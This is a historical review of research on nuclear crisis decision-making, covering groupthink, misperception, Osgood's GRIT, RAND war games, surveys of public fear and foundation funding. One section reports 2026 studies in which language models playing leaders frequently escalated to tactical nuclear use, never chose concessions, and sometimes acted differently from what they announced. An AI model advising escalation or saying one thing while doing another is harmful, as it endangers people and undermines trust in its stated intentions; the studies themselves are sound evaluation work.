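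A single crisis that ended in war also can't show which of its features caused the war. *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) compared 1914 with the Cuban missile crisis. In 1914, British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents increasingly exaggerated the other side's desire for power and played down their own side's. Winter contrasts this with American and Soviet newspapers in 1962. The contrast fits the theory, but the two crises differed in many other ways, including the existence of nuclear weapons. Few studies of crises built on earlier ones in this way, and Hermann (1969) complained that most had produced no cumulative knowledge.

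President Kennedy took the lesson of 1914 from *The Guns of August*, a popular history by Barbara Tuchman. His brother Robert recalled him mentioning it during the Cuban crisis, two or three years before the main Stanford papers appeared. The Pentagon later took an interest in the Stanford method. In a 1975 report for the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, David McCormick described research on how Israelis had perceived threat and time pressure in the wars of 1967 and 1973. The researchers coded public documents by hand and compared the results with those of a computer. The report shows that officials thought the method might be useful, but not that they used it in a crisis.

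### Groupthink

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, argued in a 1972 book that the danger could lie in the group around a leader. He had wondered how Kennedy's able advisers could approve the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which failed within three days. Janis thought members of a close-knit group may want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. He called this groupthink. The group overrates its own strength and morality, members keep their doubts to themselves, and some protect the leader from unwelcome information.

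Janis saw the same pattern in the failure to prepare for Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea in 1950 and the escalation in Vietnam. He contrasted these decisions with the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. In the missile crisis, Kennedy skipped some meetings, brought in outside experts and had small groups criticise each other's proposals. Janis recommended similar measures to other leaders.

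The cases can't test the theory, because Janis chose them knowing how they had turned out. A historian who knows that a decision failed is more likely to look for signs of bad discussion and to find them. Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth tried to reduce this problem in 1987 by rating how American presidents had handled 19 crises since the Second World War. Crises handled with better procedures tended to have better outcomes. But the raters relied on histories by writers who also knew the outcomes, and the political scientist David Welch disputed their reading of the cases.

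Later tests supported some parts of the theory more than others. In a 1977 experiment by the psychologist Matie Flowers, groups proposed more solutions when their leader encouraged discussion than when the leader stated a preference early. Whether the members already knew each other made little difference. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues analysed historians' descriptions of Janis's cases and several others. Their results matched much of what Janis had said about how the groups behaved. Poor procedures and domineering leaders predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but close-knit groups and outside threats did not.

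These results undermine the most distinctive part of Janis's theory, the claim that closeness within a group causes bad decisions. They do less to undermine his practical advice, since a leader who wants honest criticism should still avoid announcing a preference too soon. But Kennedy had already changed his methods after the Bay of Pigs, a decade before Janis published, so the missile crisis is evidence that a government can learn from its own failure. Janis later turned that experience into advice for others.

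### Misperception

Jervis gave a broader account in a 1976 book that combined psychological experiments with diplomatic history. People fit new information to what they already believe, so a leader who expects hostility will see it in an ambiguous act. Leaders also know that their own weapons are defensive and tend to assume that the enemy knows it too. When the enemy arms in response, leaders take this as proof of aggression. Jervis (1988) described how this process might end in nuclear war if leaders came to see war as inevitable and a first strike as the only way to limit the destruction.

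In a 1981 book, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow examined 26 crises, paying particular attention to those in which one government challenged another's commitment and expected it to back down. He found that these challengers often had little reason for confidence. They faced trouble at home or feared losing their position abroad, and because they needed the challenge to succeed, they persuaded themselves that it would. A stronger threat might not deter such a government, and might even increase the fear driving it. This contradicts deterrence theory's usual advice to make commitments clearer.

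John Orme, another political scientist, replied in 1987 that in several of these cases the defender had looked weak, so the challenger's gamble made sense. Lebow disagreed. The dispute is hard to settle because a historian has to decide what a reasonable leader would have believed at the time, and knowing that the leader failed makes the belief look foolish. Collections of crises also understate how often deterrence works, because a government that is successfully deterred never starts a crisis.

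The research on misperception reached the government through Jervis himself. The CIA brought him in as a visiting scholar in the late 1970s, and he helped examine why its analysts had failed to foresee the Iranian revolution. This is better evidence of use than exists for most scholars' work, although it concerned intelligence about a revolution and not a nuclear crisis. The NRC committee later presented similar findings to people working on crisis management.

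### Osgood's proposal

In a 1962 book, Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a way that one country might reverse a spiral of hostility driven by fear and misperception. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A government would announce a small concession in advance and explain that it was meant to reduce tension. It would invite the other side to choose a concession to make in return, but would carry out its own on schedule even if the other side promised nothing. If the other side responded, the next step could be larger. The government would keep its ability to retaliate throughout, and would resist any attempt to exploit its concessions.

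GRIT differs from ordinary negotiation because nobody has to agree on terms before the first step. It also differs from copying the opponent's last move, because it calls for several concessions before giving up. The announcements matter because a suspicious opponent may take an unexplained concession for weakness or a trick.

The psychologists Svenn Lindskold and Michael Collins tested the idea in 1978 with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Thirty-two groups and 32 individuals played 30 trials each against one of four programmed strategies, one of them modelled on GRIT. The GRIT strategy drew more cooperation, but its advantage faded. If the players were divided evenly, only eight groups and eight individuals faced each strategy. The players also knew which moves were cooperative, whereas a government often can't tell whether a rival is making a real concession or scrapping a weapon it no longer wants.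 The experiment showed only that announced concessions can win cooperation from suspicious strangers for a while.

### Did Kennedy follow the plan?

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in a 1967 article, "The Kennedy Experiment", that this speech began a real test of ideas like Osgood's. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Khrushchev announced that his country had stopped producing strategic bombers. In August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. That autumn the United States sold wheat to the Soviet Union. Etzioni thought that each side had answered the other's gestures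 and that tension had fallen as a result.

The sequence resembles GRIT, which Osgood had published before the events began. But the standard accounts credit the speech mainly to Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, and Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had met Khrushchev that spring and urged Kennedy to make a new approach. They do not show that Kennedy or his advisers were following Osgood's plan. Etzioni's case rests on the resemblance, which is not enough to show that the theory influenced the events.

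The Soviet response also has other possible explanations. The Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both leaders, and their governments had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and had a reason to improve relations with the West. The two governments signed the hotline agreement ten days after the speech, but the Soviet Union had already accepted the link in April. The United States also gave up little with its promise on testing, because it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November.

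Kennedy would therefore probably have sought a test ban without Osgood. The episode is still some evidence that announced gestures can help two governments reach an agreement they both already want. It doesn't show how such gestures would affect a government that wants to exploit them. Jervis named Osgood and Etzioni among the analysts who thought misperception played a part in the Cold War, and GRIT depends on that diagnosis. GRIT is better suited to a frightened rival, as described by the spiral model, than to the aggressor described by deterrence theory.

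### Two games at RAND

Crisis games involved officials more directly than any of this research did. In the mid-1950s, two divisions of RAND built rival games, both called "Cold War Game" (Emery 2021, *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*).

The mathematicians' game came first, in 1954. Players managed 19 countries with simple economies based on five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, sabotage rivals and go to war, and a table set the damage from each hydrogen-bomb attack. A first attack, for example, destroyed 50 per cent of a country's capital and killed 30 per cent of its population. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, hoped that such a game could eventually predict the results of a strategy. He wanted experts to supply data and help build the model, but not to use their intuition once play began.

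In one early game, the American and Soviet players began by using hydrogen bombs, and a player running an imaginary Middle East then occupied both countries. The last game ended in atomic war after about two simulated years. RAND's social scientists thought the whole design was unrealistic, but Helmer replied that he had not aimed for detailed realism.

The social scientists, led by Hans Speier and Herbert Goldhamer, played their own version four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Area specialists played governments and could do anything the referees considered plausible. A separate committee called "Nature" introduced famines, deaths of leaders and other events that no government controlled. Three senior State Department officers joined the last round, which took up almost all the players' time for a month.

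Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds. W. Phillips Davison, a RAND social scientist, wrote that players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility". He said that people who had called for bold policies in their writing became as cautious as the officials they had criticised, and that they judged real foreign policy differently afterwards. The players also learned how frustrating the French could be as allies, and how easily a Soviet policy that looked peaceful could divide NATO.

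Emery argues that realism made the difference, because it engaged the players' emotions and moral sense even though they did not talk about morality. That is plausible, but comparing the two games can't prove it, because they had different players, rules and purposes. The social scientists told most of their teams to act as they thought the real governments would, and referees could reject an unreasonable move, so much of the caution may have come from the instructions. Four games are also a very small sample. Even if each had a one in four chance of ending in nuclear use, there would be about a 32 per cent chance that none of them did.

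### From RAND to Berlin

The social scientists' method spread quickly. In 1958 the State Department considered using it to train diplomats, and Davison took it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield adopted it. Reid Pauly later studied 26 games from 1958 to 1972, and Emery reports that players used nuclear weapons in only two. Experienced officials and strategists were more reluctant to use them than other players. They rarely gave moral reasons, and worried more about retaliation, practical usefulness and their country's reputation, which fits poorly with Emery's emphasis on ethics. Of 77 participants who answered a survey, about 65 per cent said their emotional involvement had been "extreme" or "intense".

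Schelling ran games on the Berlin crisis for officials in September 1961, a month after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. The players included people working on the real crisis. The organisers were struck most by how hard it was to start a war, because both teams kept finding reasons to avoid the next step. Schelling valued games because an opponent can do something that a lone analyst would never have thought of. The games gave officials practice with a crisis that was still going on, but it is hard to trace any later decision to them. A team's reluctance to start an imaginary war also doesn't show that real governments would be equally reluctant.

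Harold Guetzkow of Northwestern University tried to make games more scientific with his Inter-Nation Simulation, begun in the late 1950s. People made decisions for imaginary countries, and equations worked out the effects on each country's economy, military forces and political support. Researchers could repeat the game and change one feature at a time, which made it a better experiment than the RAND games. Brody, who later worked on the 1914 study, used it to examine the spread of nuclear weapons, and found that alliances in the game became less cohesive when more countries had the weapons. But the results showed how students behaved in a simulated world, and the equations used to simulate it were themselves theories about politics.

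The basic problem with using a game to forecast a nuclear crisis is that there has never been a nuclear war to compare the games with. A forecasting method can earn trust if its earlier forecasts came true, and weather forecasters can check theirs every day. Researchers can learn how often a result occurs under a game's rules by playing more games, but not whether the rules are right. Games also differ from real crises because the players know that nobody will die.

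Goldhamer wanted players to discover questions and defend their judgments, and he did not claim to test strategies. Games can help players do this even if the events in them never happen. This was the most realistic use of crisis games, and it fits the idea that research can influence policy through the people who take part. The evidence that it worked comes mainly from what players and organisers said afterwards.

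### When computers play the leaders

By the 1980s, researchers were replacing human players with computer programs. For his Carnegie-funded project, Davis first wrote short stories in which a leader plausibly decides to strike first, then looked for lines of reasoning the stories shared. Most involved desperation and fatalism more than calculation. The most dangerous beliefs were that total war was inevitable and that the enemy was almost certain to strike if one's own side did not. He thought staff could prepare information and checklists in advance to challenge such beliefs in a crisis. Davis said that nobody could validate such models against real events. Their value was in making assumptions explicit so that people could argue about them.

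Language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, can now play leaders without a programmer writing out their reasoning. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Its 30 options ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time, and the program occasionally simulated an accident by making a nuclear-level move more extreme.

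At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it had chosen. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games but in all eight games with a deadline.

The rules encouraged escalation, as those of the RAND mathematicians' game may also have done. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats of strategic attack counted for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear use wore down both sides' forces, but the published rules did not score civilian deaths. Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, both leaders learned that failure to act preemptively meant "certain destruction".

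Payne answers that the set-up did not determine the models' choices, because the three models behaved very differently under the same conditions. He is partly right, since GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns in a scenario about alliances without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. But differences between the models don't show how often any of them would use nuclear weapons under other rules. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that researchers need to calibrate the models against human behaviour.

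A second study in the same year gave a very different impression. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 short scenarios and asked eight language models to choose from a fixed list of responses. They varied the country and the wording, repeated every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. The models chose nuclear threats more often, between 8 and 22 per cent of the time depending on the model.

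The two results are closer than they look, because Payne counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of such games would include it. The remaining gap probably comes from the rules, the scenarios and how each side reacted to the other. Both studies used GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't explain all of it.

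Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. The researchers could not tell whether this gap reflected bias or real differences in the two countries' positions.

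How much this matters depends on what the games are for. If researchers want to know how AI systems behave when asked for military advice, the results are direct evidence, although a different format may produce different behaviour. If researchers want to predict human leaders, language models are a weaker substitute than the diplomats who played at RAND. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and recommend collecting experts' responses to the same scenarios. Those responses would show whether the models answer like experts, but experts answering a questionnaire may not behave like a president in a crisis.

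## What did research on public fear of nuclear war change?

Psychologists also studied people who had no say over nuclear weapons, and found that most Americans expected to die if a nuclear war came, seldom worried about it and did nothing to prevent it. Related research on how people judge danger changed the way American regulators dealt with nuclear power and pollution. There is little sign that any of this work changed policy on nuclear weapons, although the White House did respond to the protest movement of the early 1980s.

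### What Americans believed, felt and did

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the social psychologist Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 surveys and experiments dating back to 1945. In a 1983 Gallup poll, about half of Americans thought nuclear war within ten years was unlikely, and about a quarter thought it fairly likely. When researchers asked people in Pittsburgh about the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes, the average answer was one in three. In a Chicago survey, it was one in two.

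The share of people who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40 per cent in the 1950s to about 70 per cent in 1983. In the early 1950s, 68 per cent thought the armed forces would at least prevent heavy damage. When interviewers asked people to describe a nuclear war, they talked more about ruined buildings and empty land than about the injured, whereas Hiroshima survivors talk almost entirely about human suffering.

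When an interviewer raised the subject, most people said nuclear war frightened them, but they rarely thought about it otherwise. About 77 per cent supported a mutual freeze, in which both superpowers would stop adding to their nuclear weapons. Yet hardly anyone wrote to a politician, gave money to a campaign or signed a petition. The answers varied surprisingly little with age, income or politics.

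Fiske compared the average citizen to a friend with cancer who had a one in three chance of dying but seldom thought about it. Some psychiatrists believed that this kind of calm had to be a defence. Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed Hiroshima survivors, called it "psychic numbing": people shut off feelings that are too painful, and so stop resisting the danger. Fiske had a simpler explanation. Nuclear war was seldom on people's minds, and most of them did not believe they could do anything about it. The few who did act had different beliefs:

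| | Can citizens prevent nuclear war? | Can people survive it? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | No | No | Nothing |
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | Wrote letters, gave money |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Built shelters, stored food |

This pattern fits Fiske's explanation but does not prove it, since joining a campaign may give people confidence that campaigns work. Numbing is even harder to test, because someone who has suppressed a fear gives an interviewer the same answer as someone who never felt it. Some therapists known for peace activism reported patients with vivid images of nuclear destruction, but people who seek out such therapists are not typical. Fiske noted that nobody seemed to have interviewed a representative sample in depth.

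### Were children terrified?

Psychiatrists made more alarming claims about children, on weaker evidence. In 1962 a New York committee began pilot studies that asked children about the world situation. It tried four versions of its questionnaire, all in the New York area. Escalona (1964) described the studies and warned against generalizing from them. Twenty years later the psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack reported on questionnaires from about a thousand pupils in a few American cities. Many of the pupils described deep fear of nuclear war, but they were not a random sample of American children.

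By the time Beardslee reviewed the subject in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (1986), researchers had some larger surveys. A 1985 study in West Germany questioned 3,499 people aged 9 to 18. According to Peace Magazine's *Dealing With Nuclear Anxieties In Children*, 53 per cent of the girls and 47 per cent of the boys expected their country to be in a nuclear war within 15 or 20 years. However, a child can expect a war without being ill or even especially anxious.

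The evidence that fear of nuclear war harmed children was mostly correlational. *The psychosocial impact and developmental implications of the threat of nuclear war* (Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger, 1987) found that among 270 adolescents in the Midwest, those who felt most threatened were also more pessimistic about their own futures. The threat may have made them pessimistic, or pessimistic teenagers may worry more about everything, including nuclear war. Fiske saw the same problem in studies that linked nuclear anxiety to drug use and low self-esteem. A 1994 review, *Children's and Adolescents' Response to the Prospect of Nuclear War*, found a large literature on adolescents but very little on young children.

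### A film as an experiment

On 20 November 1983 the ABC television network broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Between 80 and 100 million Americans watched it. Campaigners hoped it would turn viewers against nuclear weapons, and conservatives feared it would, so researchers had an unusual chance to test how a frightening message affects its audience.

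*The Day After* did not change what people wanted the government to do. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. Views on nuclear war and defence stayed much the same, and the one surprising change was a rise in support for President Reagan. Fiske cited about a dozen other reports that also found no effect on policy preferences. She thought earlier media research should have led people to expect this. Most people already favoured a mutual nuclear freeze, and the film did not discuss policy.

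The film and the publicity around it did affect how people thought and felt. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more, considered survival less likely and less desirable, and had less confidence that their own political actions could help. Even so, more of them intended to act against nuclear war. Fiske's review had found no effect on people's confidence in their political actions, so the evidence on that point conflicts.

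Schofield and Pavelchak also found many of the changes in people who had not watched the film. Magazines, campaigners and officials had been arguing about it for weeks, so people surveyed on the night of the broadcast, before it began, had already heard much of the argument. The surveys from that night are good evidence about the effect of the film itself, but they could have missed an effect of the publicity.

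Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, measured the emotional effect of *The Day After* on 37 volunteers. Average anxiety, on a scale from 20 to 80, rose from 40.90 before the film to 54.73 just after it. Depression and hostility also rose. Three days later, the 19 people who returned a follow-up questionnaire averaged 42.17 for anxiety, slightly below their 43.75 before the film. The volunteers were mostly well educated, about a third had been active in groups concerned with nuclear war, and those who dropped out may have recovered more slowly. Daniel and his colleagues also compared their results with an older study, in which men's anxiety rose by 14 points after a film about accidents in a woodworking shop, compared with 11 points after *The Day After*.

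Very few viewers acted at once. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that ABC received about 1,000 calls, roughly one for every 100,000 viewers. Some people contacted antinuclear groups, but Fiske found they mainly wanted information. Nuclear war faded from people's minds again within several weeks.

A 1987 ABC series with the opposite politics, *Amerika*, showed Soviet troops occupying the United States under a United Nations flag. It had an equally small effect on one measure, opinion of the United Nations. EPPC (1987), a conservative research centre in Washington, reported results from William Adams, one of Crossen's co-authors. Before the series, 49 per cent of his sample thought the United Nations was doing a good job, and afterwards 50 per cent of those he questioned again thought so.

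### Dread and unfamiliarity

The research on fear that regulators used most came from arguments about nuclear power. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared accident statistics with economic benefits and concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from activities they don't choose. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, psychologists in Eugene, Oregon, doubted that past behaviour showed what people wanted, so they asked people directly, which became known as the psychometric approach.

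In a 1978 study with two colleagues, they asked 76 members of the local League of Women Voters and their spouses to rate 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations and nuclear power, on nine scales. These included whether people chose the risk, whether scientists understood it, whether it was new and whether it could kill many people at once.

The researchers averaged the ratings for each hazard and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces a group of correlated scales with a single score. In larger studies, one of which covered 90 hazards and 18 scales, two scores captured most of the pattern in the ratings. One, dread, combined qualities such as lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. The other, unfamiliarity, combined newness, delayed effects, and dangers that people could not see or that science did not understand. Nuclear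 power scored high on both, and nuclear weapons were near the top for dread. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted the government to regulate it.

These results helped explain why experts and the public disagreed. The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' answers closely followed estimates of deaths per year. The League members agreed that nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, but they also considered a possible disaster.

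The two scores explain differences between hazards better than differences between people. Averaging hides disagreement between individuals, and the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later found that the approach explained only about a fifth of the variation in their judgements of risk.

The National Science Foundation paid for much of this research. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, commissioned the Oregon group to write a guide to acceptable risk, which was published in 1980. The state of Nevada later hired Slovic and others to study public fear of a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that its priorities followed public concern more closely than its own experts' estimates of risk. The next year it advised officials to treat the public as a legitimate partner when communicating about risk.

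Official guidance stopped treating public fear as mere ignorance, which is a good example of conceptual use of research. Regulators would have had to deal with that fear anyway after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, but the research gave them a way to understand it. Regulators also needed the research more than military planners did, because local opposition could delay a reactor or a waste site for years, while a president could usually deploy a missile without consulting the public.

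### What reached the White House

The freeze movement has the strongest claim to have influenced nuclear policy. In spring 1982 senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield proposed an immediate freeze. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner answered with a plan that would let new American missiles go to Europe before a freeze, and 61 senators sponsored it, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*. Reagan replied to the movement in a radio address on 17 April, saying that a freeze "would be fine if we were equal in strategic capability" and that his government was preparing new talks on reducing long-range weapons (Reagan Library, 1982). In July he urged the House to back a substitute for the freeze resolution (*Letter to the Speaker and Members of the House of Representatives*), and the substitute won by two votes.

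The antinuclear movement forced the Reagan administration to respond, and may have hastened arms control talks. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives antinuclear protest much of the credit for Reagan's later turn to arms control. The psychiatrist Frank (1986) thought, in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Psychology of Power*, that marches, conferences and medical articles had made no appreciable difference to the arms race. Both can be partly right, because Reagan opened talks while continuing to build weapons. Neither view gives the surveys of public fear an important role, and the movement's organisers already knew that a freeze was popular.

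Doctors reached the public mainly with medical facts. Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American group, argued that hospitals could not cope with the burns and radiation sickness after a nuclear attack. The screenwriter of *The Day After* used the group's material, and its members appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. The group still claims, in *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018), that the film had a major role in shaping public opinion. The surveys do not support this claim for opinions on policy.

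The film may have mattered more through its effect on Reagan, who saw it at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the film and the other events of that autumn led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy." But Reagan had already said in the April 1982 address that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy, since Reagan went ahead with the new missiles in Europe and still saw missile defence as the best hope. The Cipher Brief's *Apocalypse Now and Then* adds that Soviet audiences did not see the film until 1987, when their country was already changing. The diary is good evidence that the film moved Reagan, but his decisions had many other causes, including the alarms of 1983.

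Psychologists' warnings about fear did affect one small administrative decision. Professional associations had predicted that *The Day After* might cause psychiatric harm, and Daniel and colleagues report that the Federal Emergency Management Agency increased its staffing in case they were right. The warnings turned out to be exaggerated, and hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

Children's fears also came up in a November 1982 speech in which Reagan asked for 100 new MX missiles. Time's *In a key arms address, the President proposes a controversial basing plan* reported his line "Our children should not grow up frightened," and the Reagan Library (1982) transcript includes his complaint about terrified letters that schoolchildren had sent him as class assignments. Activists took frightened children as a reason to stop building weapons, while Reagan thought they needed reassurance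 and a stronger deterrent, and a survey of children's fears could not show which policy would make them safer.

In a Time poll soon after the speech, support for building the MX was 35 per cent, down from 45 per cent in September 1981. But the share of Americans who thought the country had enough nuclear weapons had also fallen, from 71 per cent in October to 59 per cent, so people could dislike a particular missile and still want more weapons.

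### Was it science or campaigning?

Many researchers thought public anxiety could help prevent war. Hamburg (1986), in *Understanding and Preventing Nuclear War*, listed wishful thinking and denial among "our worst enemies in the nuclear arena". Hamburg, a psychiatrist, was president of the Carnegie Corporation, which paid for much of the decade's research on avoiding nuclear war. He praised medical organisations for making people aware of the facts. On this view, doctors had a duty to warn people about nuclear war, just as they would about any other preventable cause of death.

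Critics thought the researchers were helping to create the fear they claimed to measure. "Terrorizing Children" (1985), by the psychologist Joseph Adelson and the education scholar Chester Finn, argued that activists had used poor samples and leading questions to justify frightening lessons in schools (listed in Kramer's 1985 bibliography of the field, *Nuclear Psychology*). The child psychiatrist Robert Coles found that nuclear war mainly troubled the children of well-off, politically active parents, while poorer children had more immediate worries. Finn became an assistant secretary of education later in 1985.

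The critics were right about many of the studies of children, which could not support claims about a whole generation. Their criticism does not apply to the best work on adults. Several of the psychologists who studied *The Day After* sympathised with the antinuclear movement, yet they reported that the film had not changed people's views on policy. Fiske warned her colleagues that people who worry about nuclear war tend to assume that everyone else does too, a bias that could also affect surveys on AI risk. But she ended her review with advice on how to encourage activism, which shows how closely the roles of researcher and activist were mixed.

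Frank's more practical objection was that appeals to fear and compassion were especially unlikely to influence national leaders, who had risen by mastering such feelings and could dismiss people who appealed to them as cowards and sentimentalists. He did not test this, and Reagan's diary suggests that at least one leader could be moved. Judging by the surveys, the campaign to frighten the public had a different weakness, which was that most Americans already feared nuclear war and favoured a freeze but did not think they could influence the government. Fiske therefore advised campaigners to pair every frightening message with an action that ordinary people could take and that seemed likely to work.

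## What did foundation money buy, and what happened when it left?

The Carnegie Corporation, which Hamburg led, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations paid for much of the American research on nuclear war in the 1970s and 1980s. Their grants kept American and Soviet scientists talking, helped to produce one important law, the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, and paid to train people who later ran defence policy. The grants also led, without anyone planning it, to a long study of how well experts can forecast politics. The foundations moved most of the money elsewhere within a few years of the Soviet collapse.

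### What the foundations spent

In March 1973 the Ford Foundation's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security and arms control. The foundation's president, McGeorge Bundy, had been a Harvard dean and then Kennedy's national security adviser. According to Harvard legend, he and the chemist Paul Doty planned the centres over a pitcher of martinis. Harvard received $3 million for a new centre, and Cornell received $400,000 over five years. MIT and an institute in Geneva also received early grants. The money arrived quickly because Bundy avoided the foundation's usual procedures.

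Hamburg explained the Avoiding Nuclear War programme in Carnegie Corporation's *Annual Report 1983* (1983). It was one of four new programmes, and the others dealt with education, child development and poorer countries. Carnegie budgeted about $20 million for all its grants the following year, and only part of that went to research on nuclear war. Hamburg wanted specialists on weapons, on the Soviet Union and on human behaviour under stress to work together, and he planned "linkage" grants to put them in regular contact with officials.

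Hamburg was particularly interested in crisis prevention. The superpowers had got through confrontations over Berlin, Cuba and the Middle East, but he doubted that leaders under such stress could do so every time. He wanted the superpowers to agree on rules and procedures for avoiding such confrontations, even if they remained hostile. The risk reduction centres of 1987 were a modest version of this idea.

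MacArthur spent the most. Ruth Adams, a former editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, directed its programme for seven years and helped distribute $133 million to 655 recipients. That averages about $200,000 per recipient and $19 million a year, nearly as much as Carnegie had budgeted for all its grants in 1984. The recipients included Harvard, Cornell and Daniel Ellsberg, the former RAND analyst who had leaked the Pentagon Papers.

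None of these sums went to social science alone. MacArthur also supported physicists, some of whom were campaigners as well as researchers. Missile defence experts at Cornell helped organise a boycott of Reagan's missile defence programme, and by 1987 more than half the physicists in the 20 leading American departments had pledged not to work on it.

### Fellows and foreign contacts

Harvard's centre supported 11 fellows in its first year and 21 in its second, and more than 400 passed through it over the next 25 years. William Perry, who led a research group at Stanford, later became secretary of defense. So did Ashton Carter, one of the younger scholars who worked on Harvard's Avoiding Nuclear War Project in the 1980s. The Harvard Kennedy School, the centre's home, also lists an ambassador to NATO and a deputy secretary of state among those scholars. The political scientist Joseph Nye, who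 helped to run the project, thought training them was perhaps its most important result. He believed the clearest way to carry an idea into government was "inside a skull", meaning in the mind of someone who went to work there.

It is less clear how many of these careers depended on the centres. Perry had been a senior Pentagon official before he went to Stanford, and Nye had run President Carter's policy on the spread of nuclear weapons before Carnegie's programme existed. A university describing its own influence also names the fellows who reached high office and leaves out the hundreds who did not. Cornell's programme, which began in 1970 and grew with Ford's money, produced no secretaries of defense and became better known for its critics of the arms race. Harvard received more than seven times as much money from the 1973 appropriation, but its fellows also benefited from its much closer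 ties to Washington, which a grant alone could not supply.

The foundations also paid for meetings between American and Soviet experts, including a series for scientists that Ford supported. Doty travelled to Russia 42 times, and the Kennedy School credits his ideas with contributing to the ABM Treaty. But the governments signed the treaty in 1972, a year before Ford's large grant to Harvard, so the new centre can't have contributed to it, even if Doty's earlier contacts did.

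In the 1980s Carnegie, MacArthur and the smaller W. Alton Jones foundation supported a group of American and Soviet scientists who worked out options for arms control after Gorbachev came to power. Hamburg (1996) wrote in *A Perspective on Carnegie Corporation's Program 1983-1997* that the Soviet participants in Carnegie's projects included several of Gorbachev's key advisers. He saw "reason to believe" that the discussions had contributed to the change in Soviet foreign policy. His claim is cautious, but he had paid for the discussions. Gorbachev also had a failing economy to worry about, so the meetings could more plausibly explain which proposals he adopted than why he wanted to change course.

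### The Nunn-Lugar law

The best case for the foundations began with a failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. The Soviet Union, which had about 27,000 nuclear weapons, was starting to break up. At Harvard, Carter, a physicist, led a six-month study of what might happen to the weapons. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* warned that political collapse could put weapons, material or expertise into dangerous hands, and recommended American help to prevent this. The Soviets could dismantle about 2,000 weapons a year by themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*, and at that rate the job would take seven years. Carter's team thought there was "no option to wait, deliberate or negotiate at length."

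Senator Sam Nunn, the Democrat who had backed the risk reduction centres, was already worried. Shortly after the coup he went from a conference in Budapest to Moscow, met Gorbachev, and came home convinced that the United States had to help. He and Representative Les Aspin proposed using defence money for humanitarian aid and for securing the weapons. The White House gave them little support, and many members of Congress objected to sending aid abroad during hard times at home. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan in mid-November.

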